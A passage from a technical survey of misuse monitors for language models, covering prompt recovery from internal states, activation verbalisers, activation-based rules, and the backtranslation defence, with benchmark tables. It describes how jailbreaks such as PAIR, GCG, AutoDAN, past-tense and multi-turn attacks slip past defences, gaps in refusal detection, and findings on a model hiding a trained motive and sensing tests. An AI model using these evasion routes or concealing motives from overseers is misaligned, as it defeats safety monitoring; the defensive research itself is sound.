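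s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called *injective*.

The theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, as most chat models do. Their components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the usual choices satisfy. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

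The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different internal states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts give the same state. A training step can't turn a region of possible weights that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result extends from one pair to every pair.

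Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so two states could in principle differ by too little to detect. Nikolaou and colleagues tested six models by comparing the final-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, about five billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and again found no collisions. They also found none in models with heavily rounded weights, which many operators use to save memory.

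### Rebuilding the prompt token by token

By the theorem, the last token's state is enough to identify the whole prompt, but no efficient algorithm is known for recovering the prompt from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at every position of one layer, along with the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. At the first position, try a candidate token, run the model on it, and compare the resulting state with the observed one.
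2. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise, use the model's gradients to choose a more promising candidate and try again.
3. Move to the next position and test each candidate after the tokens already recovered.
4. Continue to the last position.

Once the earlier tokens are known, only one token can produce the observed state. The number of trials is therefore at most the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary. A blind search over whole prompts would need as many trials as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length.

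SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. With heavily rounded versions of two larger models, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, taking about 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral 7B and 549 for Llama 3.1 8B. At the Llama rate of 55 seconds per token, recovering a 500-token role-play jailbreak would take more than seven hours.

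In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski tried a variant that adjusts a continuous stand-in for each token until the model's state matches the target, and only then looks for the nearest real token. On GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. That rose to 97.5% when they doubled the number of optimisation steps and tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens at each position instead of 2,000. They also ran both methods on the same 100 prompts:

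| Method | Exact recovery | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, standard settings | 73% | 17.8 |
| Gradient-based, high-accuracy settings | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

SIPIT is faster and more accurate than the variant. Most of the variant's errors were on very common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. It nearly always recovered names, technical terms and digits correctly, whereas text-based inverters often get names wrong. The variant can also detect its own failures, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch between the states that grows at every later position.

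### Why an exact copy is not enough

For a provider monitoring its own service, SIPIT only recovers the disguised prompt, which the provider already has. Injectivity is also no evidence that the model has understood the request, because the theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model can't distinguish a recipe from a bomb plan, but it still gives each prompt its own state. A misuse monitor needs nearly the reverse of injectivity, since it should infer the same request from a hundred disguised versions of it. SIPIT would return each version as a different prompt.

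Exact recovery is useful when someone has the states but not the text. If several computers share the work of running a model, one in the middle of the chain could reconstruct the user's prompt and pass it to an ordinary classifier. Exact recovery also means that a provider can't protect users' privacy by deleting their prompts if it keeps the states for later investigations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored states should carry the same data-protection obligations as the prompts themselves.

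### Translating states into words

A monitor could instead translate the states into a description of how the model interpreted the prompt. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) built GuardT2I to do this for image generators. An image generator first converts the prompt into an embedding, which guides the image it produces. Attackers look for strings of gibberish whose embeddings resemble that of a forbidden prompt, so that they can get the forbidden image past a text filter. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the embedding back into a sentence, then checks that sentence for banned content and compares it with the original prompt. The two should mean much the same if the prompt is ordinary, so a large difference is also a warning sign.

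Forbidden content is hard to hide in that setting, because it has to be in the embedding to reach the picture. A chat model has no such single bottleneck. Its representation of a request may be spread over many layers and positions, so a tool that reads one activation may miss it.

The main current tool for chat models is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and generates a description of it. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's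 own internal state after processing the description isn't the original activation, so a further learned step converts that state into the estimate.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

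where E is the average over many activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the score requires readable English, and some early runs drifted into garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model.

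The verbaliser is rewarded for describing whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may be the grammar of the current sentence or the likely next word rather than what the user wants. Even if the description includes the request, a monitor would need a further step to pick it out.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce them. For example, an NLA described a passage on Korean historical records as citing a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A misuse monitor could therefore rely more on the general subject of a description, such as poison synthesis, than on the name of the compound. A provider can check claims about the prompt against the prompt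 itself, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, warns that similar errors could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

*Activation oracles* answer a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. That seems to suit a monitor, which could ask directly what the user is trying to obtain. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. Asked about a case that involved bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers prefer unprompted descriptions, partly because a question gives the oracle a cue from which to invent an answer. For example, a monitor that asked whether the user wanted to build a weapon would give the oracle such a cue.

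### Cost and use in production

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about half a million tokens. A monitor could instead read only the positions that matter, if its designers knew which those were. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the most revealing descriptions tended to come from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes that activation before it writes anything, so a check there could run before the user sees any harmful text.

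Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. One for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needed a day and a half of reinforcement learning on sixteen high-end processors. Two later projects may reduce the compute needed. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single verbaliser that can read several models, so a provider might not have to build a new one for each release. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a four-billion-parameter verbaliser did better on larger models' activations than verbalisers matched to those models.

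Another kind of tool uses less compute but produces words instead of full descriptions. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, applies one fixed linear transformation per layer to reveal the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The monitor would still have to infer the request from a list of concepts such as "lock" and "neighbour".

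In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that methods for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The main purpose he gives is to catch misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The same tools might also expose a user's disguised request, but they would need to be tested separately for that task.

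### Rules over activations

A monitor can also use activations without translating them into sentences. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment. To collect examples of an element, the researchers ask the model to think about it while revising short texts that illustrate it. An operator then combines the elements into rules. For example, the phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and also telling someone to click on something, telling them to provide something, or dealing with personal information.

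They tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse, with Mistral 7B as the target model. The harmless test conversations were on closely related subjects, so the racism test included ordinary questions about ethnic groups. The averages were as follows, with AUC again measuring how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones:

| Monitor | What it reads | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
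| GAVEL | Activations | 0.99 | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | Activations | 0.97 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 0.87 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 0.69 | under 1% |

GAVEL added only 0.21 milliseconds per token to the model's 31.8, so a provider could run it on all traffic. The evidence for its low false positive rate is weaker, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one outside collection of ordinary conversations and 8.8% of another, which consists of chats with an assistant and is closer to what a provider would monitor.

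The rules may explain some of these alarms. The one for election propaganda fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which seems to include a school essay on voting systems. An inferred request could distinguish the essay from propaganda. However, a reviewer can see which elements triggered a GAVEL rule and at which words, and the classifier can't invent a chronicle. But it can't report a kind of misuse that nobody has written a rule for, whereas an NLA's descriptions are open-ended.

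### What the states reveal that the output does not

The best evidence that translated states can reveal something missing from the output concerns whether the model treats a task as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of cases, although the model's output never mentioned being tested. In real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data, the figure was under 1%. The signs also became more frequent when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less frequent when they weakened it.

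In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The model had learned to conceal the motive, so its answers were unreliable evidence of it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% with other tools.

None of this involved recovering a user's disguised request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably also do well in the tests where they knew the right answer. So a translated state helps a provider only if it reveals something that a language model reading the full input would miss.

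GAVEL offers some evidence of that kind. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which they told what to look for in each category. The two did about equally well on undisguised conversations. When the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. But the harmful content was still in the text, so a stronger judge than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, might have found it.

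Internal states might help most when the answer is unreadable. If an attacker asks for the answer in a cipher, the model probably has to represent the plain meaning internally in order to encode it. GAVEL supports this idea indirectly, since its classifier was trained on English examples but detected 86% to 98% of the misuse in Spanish and Mandarin conversations. A cipher is harder than a widely spoken language, though, and the model's representation of the meaning may be weaker. Internal states are less likely to help when the attacker splits a harmful task into innocuous questions and asks them in separate conversations, because no single conversation contains the whole request.

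## Guessing the request and testing whether the model would refuse it

The backtranslation defence of Wang and colleagues detects misuse by inferring the request from the output and testing whether the target model would refuse it. It doesn't use activations, and its basic form doesn't need token probabilities.

The name comes from machine translation, where backtranslation means translating a text back into its original language, but this defence uses only one language. The name has caused some confusion. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing jailbreaks and defences, describes the method as translating content across languages to neutralise attacks. Anyone comparing published scores for "backtranslation" should check which procedure the researchers ran.

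### The procedure

In full, the defence works as follows:

1. The target model M receives the user's prompt S and writes an answer O. The system holds the answer back.
2. If O is already a refusal, the system sends the user a fixed refusal message and stops.
3. Otherwise, an inverter reads O, without the prompt, and writes the inferred request S′.
4. The system checks how well S′ explains O. If the fit is poor, it discards the guess and sends O to the user.
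5. M receives S′ as a prompt and writes a second answer, O′.
6. If O′ is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. If not, the user gets O exactly as M wrote it.

The system generates an answer before judging anything because it uses the answer as evidence. The inverter doesn't see the prompt, so a role-play or a string of gibberish can't mislead it directly. It usually writes a short, plain request, the kind on which safety training works best. The attacker needed a disguise only because the target model would have refused the plain request, so step 5 has the model decide again whether to refuse, this time on a plain version that it normally judges correctly. The provider doesn't have to train a classifier or draw up a list of forbidden topics.

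The system uses the second answer only as a test, then discards it. If the request passes, the user gets the answer the model would have given without the monitor. Defences that alter the prompt don't preserve that answer. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt with random characters swapped and returns an answer to one of the damaged copies. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this lowered the average quality of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to ordinary prompts from 8.71 to 7.35 out of 10, whereas backtranslation lowered it only to 8.60. If the request fails, the system always sends the same refusal message, because the wording of a real refusal might help an attacker improve the next attempt.

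Even with a perfect inverter, the monitor can catch only harmful requests that the target model would refuse if asked plainly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on a model that never had safety training. If a developer's safety training didn't cover some kind of misuse, the monitor has the same gap.

### The charity theft, step by step

The disguised prompt in the charity example came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies. The prompt cast GPT-3.5-turbo as a criminal mastermind and told it to begin its reply with "Sure, here is a plan to steal from", followed by a blank for the victim. The model began its reply that way, then gave an objective, a time frame and a first stage of reconnaissance.

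The inverter received only this plan and produced the guess "Steal from a high-value target." When prompted with that guess, GPT-3.5-turbo replied that it could not help with illegal activities, including stealing. The system detected the refusal, withheld the plan and sent the user the message "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request."

The same disguised prompt got past two other defences. SmoothLLM garbled many of the letters but left the text legible, and the model still wrote a plan. The second defence uses GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the target model. The paraphrase changed the "criminal mastermind" to an "accomplished criminal strategist" but kept nearly everything else, including the instruction about how to begin. Backtranslation is less prone to preserving the disguise than faithful paraphrasing because it works from the answer, where most of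 the disguise never appears.

The attacker's wording can still affect the inverter's guess through the answer. Wang and colleagues also disguised the charity request with GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string to append to the prompt. The string contained the word "Website", so the target model, Vicuna-13B, described how to steal from a charity's website. The inverter guessed "Steal from a charity or nonprofit organization website", which Vicuna also refused, so the extra word made no difference here.

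### Why the inverter looks for the most harmful request

If an inverter isn't instructed to give the most harmful of several possible requests, it could reasonably infer that the heist plan came from a request for a crime story, which the target model would probably grant.

The instruction makes the inverter guess the more harmful request when it is unclear what the user asked for. An exaggerated guess does no harm if the target model still answers it, so step 5 gives benign users some protection. But the more harmful the guess sounds, the more likely the model is to refuse it. Wang and colleagues varied the inverter and the filter in step 4 but not this instruction, so their results don't show how many attacks the instruction helps to stop or how many benign users it turns away.

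### Discarding guesses that do not fit the answer

The inverter sometimes writes a request that doesn't match the answer. If the target model refuses the mistaken guess, a benign user loses a good answer. To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues calculate how probable the answer would have been if the user had made the inferred request:

l = (1/N) Σᵢ log P_M(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Here Oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and P_M is the probability the target model assigns to it, given the inferred request and the preceding tokens. The sum runs over the first N = 150 tokens. If l is below a threshold γ, the system discards the guess. With natural logarithms, a threshold of −2.0 requires the tokens' probabilities to have a geometric mean of at least 13.5%, and a threshold of −1.0 raises this to 37%.

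They tested the filter with Vicuna-13B as the target model. The defence success rates below are for PAIR attacks. The quality scores are GPT-4's average ratings, from 1 to 10, of the answers to 80 ordinary prompts from MT-Bench.

| Setting | Defence success rate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation, no filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Backtranslation, γ = −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
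| Backtranslation, γ = −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

Without the filter, the defence lowered quality by 0.69 points. If every wrongly refused answer scored 1, this drop would mean the system refused about one in eight ordinary prompts. A threshold of −2.0 recovered a third of the loss and let no more attacks through. Raising it to −1.0 recovered another 0.06 points but let through two more attacks out of 50. Wang and colleagues used −2.0 in their main experiments.

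When the system discards a guess, the user gets the answer without any further check. An attacker therefore benefits whenever the inverter's guess is bad enough for the filter to discard. A provider that considered this too risky could send those answers to another monitor.

Measuring the fit with the target model could also make the filter discard the requests the monitor needs to keep, because a model that would refuse a request should give the opening of a compliant answer a very low probability. Averaging over 150 tokens removes most of this effect. Once the answer has begun, the model predicts each token largely from the ones before it, and a first token with a probability of one in a million lowers l by only about 0.09. But averaging probably also makes the filter insensitive to wrong guesses, which may be why the filter recovered only a third of the lost quality. Averaging would also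 help less if a model still gave a refusal a high probability several sentences into a harmful answer. The filter could then discard correct guesses, so a threshold that suits Vicuna may not suit a model with stronger safety training.

The filter also doesn't correct for the instruction to name the most harmful request, because it uses only the likelihood and not the prior. In the lock-picking example, a guess of burglary would pass the filter.

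Because the filter needs token probabilities from the target model, Wang and colleagues used it only with the two open models they tested and not with GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Recognising a refusal

Steps 2 and 6 depend on telling a refusal from an answer. Wang and colleagues count a text as a refusal if it contains any of 28 phrases. The list has obvious choices such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". If a user asks whether it is illegal to record a phone call, a good answer will probably contain the word "illegal", and the system will replace it with a refusal at step 2, before any inversion. The list also misses some refusals, such as "I can't help with that". If the target model refused the inferred request in those words, the system would release the harmful answer.

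The phrase list may also have stopped some of the attacks credited to backtranslation. A jailbroken answer that gives a full plan and then warns that the plan is illegal counts as a refusal at step 2. The published success rates don't separate these cases from those the inverter caught.

Shen and colleagues found that a nearly identical list was a poor guide to whether an attack had succeeded. Its results agreed only slightly better than chance with the ratings three language models gave the same answers, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their rule counted every answer that didn't open with a listed phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was evasive or useless. Backtranslation has a similar problem at step 6. If the target model responds to the inferred request with vague, harmless advice instead of a refusal, the system treats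 the request as acceptable and releases the original answer, which may be much more specific.

### Results on models from 2023

Wang and colleagues published the method in August 2024 and tested it on three models from 2023: GPT-3.5-turbo, the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat, and Vicuna-13B, which its developers fine-tuned from Llama 2 without particular attention to safety. Vicuna-13B also served as the inverter in the main experiments. For the test set, they used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection.

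The attacks included GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, which evolves a long role-play prompt with a genetic algorithm, and PAP, which rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal. The table below gives defence success rates against attackers who prepared their prompts without access to any defence.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
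| GCG | Llama 2 | 66% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 8% | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 64% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8% | 76% | 80% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 64% | 72% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4% | 24% | 30% | 96% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8% | 20% | 38% | 70% |

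Backtranslation's advantage was largest against attacks disguised as fluent text. All three defences did well against GCG, because almost any change to the prompt breaks its strings. AutoDAN's prompts are coherent stories that survive swapped letters and paraphrasing. On Vicuna, backtranslation stopped 96% of them and paraphrasing only 30%. Backtranslation also stopped more than 90% of attacks with each of ten fixed jailbreak prefixes, including several that had circulated online. Against one of these, a persona called "John", SmoothLLM and paraphrasing did worse than no defence.

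Backtranslation wasn't the best defence in every case. Wang and colleagues also tested putting one example of safe behaviour in front of the user's prompt. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the target model, this stopped 98% of PAIR attacks and 90% of PAP attacks, compared with 88% and 70% for backtranslation. But the safe example stopped only 22% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna. Backtranslation was more consistent across attacks and models, which matters because a provider can't choose which attacks it will face.

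The test used only 50 requests. Against PAIR on GPT-3.5-turbo, the method scored 88% and paraphrasing scored 78%, a difference of five requests, and a 95% confidence interval for the 88% runs from about 76% to 94%. The AutoDAN results on Vicuna differ by too much to be due to chance. GCG and AutoDAN need access to a model's internals or token probabilities, so for GPT-3.5-turbo the researchers reused prompts developed on other models. For AutoDAN, they also used an older version of GPT-3.5-turbo on which the attack worked better.

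In most of the table, an attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4, rated the answer 10 out of 10. This lenient rule probably overstates how well SmoothLLM and paraphrasing work more than it does for backtranslation. Those two defences change the prompt, which can slightly weaken a harmful answer and lower its rating from 10 to 8. Backtranslation either blocks the answer or returns it unchanged, so its improvement over an undefended model can only come from refusals.

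For PAP, the judge used a scale from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. This partly explains why the PAP figures are so low, and it means they can't be compared with the other rows. The table also leaves out attackers who can query the defended system while developing their prompts, and PAIR did better with that access.

### The choice of inverter

To test whether the choice of inverter matters, Wang and colleagues kept Vicuna-13B as the target model and tried three inverters. The middle columns again show defence success rates, and the last column shows the quality of answers to ordinary prompts.

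| Inverter | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 92% | 92% | 6.42 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 98% | 94% | 96% | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 92% | 6.34 |

They conclude that the choice of inverter has little effect and that a small, inexpensive model is enough. The differences are small. Vicuna's rate against AutoDAN is 92% here and 96% in the main results with the same target model and inverter, so a gap of two requests between inverters may mean nothing. The results also fit the earlier evidence that a monitor can work despite a lot of rewording, because the target model only has to detect that the guess is harmful.

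GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest or joint-lowest success rate against every attack and the best answer quality. Fewer exaggerated guesses would explain both results, but the experiment is too small to establish this. All three inverters were general-purpose chat models of the same period, and the attacks produced readable English answers. Wang and colleagues expect their inverter to struggle with attacks that use ciphers, though a more capable model might do better.

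### Running time

The defence adds two pieces of writing to every answer that isn't already a refusal: the inferred request, which is short, and the target model's second answer, which can be as long as the first. But the system needs only enough of the second answer to tell whether it is a refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore tried stopping it after 20 tokens. They measured the average time per prompt for Vicuna-13B on one graphics processor, with answers of at most 300 tokens:

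| Defence | Ordinary prompts | GCG prompts | Defence success rate (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56 s | 53.84 s | 8% |
| Paraphrasing | 45.42 s | 31.69 s | 84% |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 s | 88.17 s | 92% |
| Backtranslation, full second answer | 86.91 s | 78.22 s | 98% |
| Backtranslation, stopping after 20 tokens | 49.86 s | 61.70 s | 96% |

On ordinary prompts, the full defence took slightly more than twice as long as no defence, and early stopping cut the extra time to 20%. The saving was smaller on GCG prompts, probably because the second answer was usually a refusal and so already short. Early stopping missed one more attack out of 50. It may also wrongly refuse fewer benign requests, since a word like "illegal" in the middle of a long second answer no longer triggers the phrase list.

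The times in seconds reflect old hardware and software, so the ratios are more useful. Early stopping should add relatively less time as answers get longer, because the inferred request and the 20 test tokens stay about the same length. But a target model that writes out its reasoning before answering would need a later cut-off, because its first 20 tokens would not show whether it would refuse.

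Average running time also understates the delay users notice. Many services show text as the model writes it, but with this defence they can't show the first word until the full answer has been written and checked. For a long answer, the user would wait many seconds instead of seeing text almost immediately.

### Later retests

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks against 29 defences using 342 harmful requests. Their set of attacks is much broader than the original one, but the target model, Vicuna-7B, is another 2023 model and smaller than the Vicuna that Wang and colleagues tested. These are some of their attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence:

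| Attack | How it disguises the request | No defence | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Appends an optimised string | 58% | 10% |
| DeepInception | Nests fictional characters | 68% | 15% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly | 74% | 26% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a role-play prompt | 50% | 27% |
| Morpheus | Adapts over several turns | 77% | 40% |
| Past tense | Asks how people used to do it | 54% | 50% |

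Averaged over all 19 attacks, backtranslation reduced the success rate from 51% to 18%. This was the sixth-lowest rate among the 29 defences, ahead of SmoothLLM at 23% and paraphrasing at 27%. The retest therefore confirms that backtranslation beats those two defences on an old model, but more attacks succeeded than in the original tests. PAIR succeeded 26% of the time against backtranslation, compared with 6% on the larger Vicuna. Possible reasons are that a 7B model may refuse fewer plain requests and that Chen and colleagues used different requests and judges.

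Backtranslation hardly helped against the past-tense attack, which turns a request for instructions into a question about history, probably because the answer is also framed as history. If a text describes how people once made a weapon, the natural guess is that the user asked how people once made it, and a model that answered that question the first time will probably answer it again. None of the other defences brought the attack's success rate below 35%.

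The size of these effects depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues had 19 automatic judges assess the attacks on the undefended model, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 2% to 98% across them. The undefended rates in the table are averages over all 19. It is unclear whether the rates with backtranslation are averages over the same judges. If they aren't, part of the apparent improvement could come from the change of judges.

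Backtranslation did much worse in a retest on newer models. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 159 harmful requests using CrescendoX, a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless messages and steers the conversation towards the harmful request. CrescendoX combines parts of two earlier attacks, and can revise a message and try again when the target model refuses. Without a defence, it succeeded on 88.7% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 84.3% of those to GPT-4o. With backtranslation, it succeeded on 79.1% and 86.2%. The defence stopped roughly one attack in ten on Llama 3 and had no measurable benefit on GPT-4o, where the increase was only about three requests.

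This doesn't show that backtranslation has stopped working on single disguised prompts, because the test used both newer models and a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues describe their version of the defence only in general terms, so it is also unclear which inverter they used and whether they included the filter. Two features of the attack probably made it harder to stop. In a multi-turn attack, each answer may reveal only part of the request, so an inverter that reads one answer at a time may infer a request the target model would accept. The attacker also gets several attempts. Even if a monitor had an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once about 65% of the time.

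## Using several guesses, reverse-trained models and separate judges

The backtranslation defence uses an ordinary chat model to make one guess at the request, then tests that guess on the target model. Other monitors make several guesses from each answer, use a model trained on reversed text to guess the request, or have a separate judge make the decision. One of these monitors also infers a request from the prompt.

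### Several guesses and a vote

A single guess doesn't show how sure the inverter was. If the inverter samples many guesses, each request should appear with a frequency close to its posterior probability. The share of harmful guesses then estimates the probability that the user asked for something harmful.

Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, built a monitor that works this way. Most of the team worked at Google. The monitor runs as follows:

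1. An input filter reads the user's prompt. If it rejects the prompt, the process ends there.
2. Otherwise the target model writes an answer, which the system holds back.
3. An inverter reads the answer and writes N questions that could have led to it.
4. The same input filter judges each of the N questions.
5. If the filter rejects more than τ of them, the system blocks the answer. If not, the user gets it.

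The filter makes the decision here, so the target model doesn't need safety training. As in the backtranslation defence, the inverter's guesses should be plainer than the disguised prompt and so easier to judge.

Suppose the inverter writes ten guesses and the system blocks the answer if the filter rejects more than two. Suppose also that the guesses follow the posterior and the filter makes no mistakes. The posterior for burglary was 3% for the ordinary lock-picking answer, so the system would block that answer about 0.3% of the time. The posterior was 38% for the version with advice on absent occupants, so the system would block that version about 80% of the time. The vote therefore restores the prior that the "most harmful" instruction drops. But this prior comes from the inverter's training text, and the provider's users may ask for harmful things more or less often than that text suggests.

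### Training an inverter on reversed text

An ordinary language model can act as the inverter if its prompt consists of the answer followed by the words "is the answer to question:". Yerram and colleagues compared this forward inverter with one trained, like PTP, on text in reverse order. The reverse-trained model learns to predict each token from the ones after it:

P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)

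A reverse-trained model can start from an answer and work backwards to a question. *BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that this is a separately trained model with its own internal representations, not an ordinary model run backwards.

PTP learned from text that the target model generated. Yerram and colleagues instead pre-trained their inverter from scratch on a general corpus, which took two weeks on two pods of Google's AI chips. An inverter trained this way doesn't depend on a particular target model, so a provider could keep using it when the target model changes.

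The filter in their tests was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, instructed to classify questions as safe or unsafe. They used four small sets of questions:

- 11 harmful questions that human annotators had labelled, all of which the filter had missed
- 72 successful jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks, which the filter had also missed
- 48 hard benign questions, written by GPT-4 to lead to answers with alarming words, such as a request for a political cartoon about gun violence
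- 49 easy benign questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions

The table shows the results for the two inverters without further fine-tuning. The middle columns show how many harmful cases the monitor missed, and the last two show false positive rates.

| Inverter | Threshold τ | Missed, human-labelled | Missed, jailbreaks | Flagged, hard benign | Flagged, easy benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
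| Reverse-trained | 2 | 2 of 11 (18.18%) | 38 of 72 (52.78%) | 0% | 8% |
| Reverse-trained | 4 | 3 of 11 | 47 of 72 | 0% | 2% |
| Reverse-trained | 6 | 3 of 11 | 50 of 72 | 0% | 2% |
| Forward | 2 | 0 of 11 | 26 of 72 | 17% | 2% |
| Forward | 4 | 4 of 11 | 40 of 72 | 12% | 0% |
| Forward | 6 | 5 of 11 | 51 of 72 | 6% | 0% |

Yerram and colleagues don't state N, the number of questions the inverter wrote per answer. A threshold of 2 is strict if N is 100 and lenient if N is 5, so another developer can't simply copy these thresholds.

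The paper's abstract describes "a drastic reduction in false negative rate with negligible impact on false positive rates". The claim about false negatives is fair for the human-labelled questions. The filter alone missed 11 of the 43 harmful questions in the full set, and adding the reverse-trained inverter at a threshold of 2 would cut this to two. The improvement was smaller for jailbreaks, because the monitor still missed more than half of the ones that got past the filter. Across all 472 harmful jailbreak cases in the collection, most of which the filter had already caught, the false negative rate would fall from 15% to 8%.

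The second half of the claim depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 2, the monitor flagged 8% of the easy benign questions, the ones closest to everyday use. The paper's main text reports that the false negative rate improved by more than 70% on the human-labelled questions and around 35% on jailbreaks. Those figures match a threshold of 4, at which the monitor flagged 2% of easy questions. No single threshold gives a provider both the miss rate in the table's first row and the false alarm rate in its second.

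These samples are also very small. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 48% for the miss rate (2 of 11) and about 3% to 19% for the false alarm rate (4 of 49).

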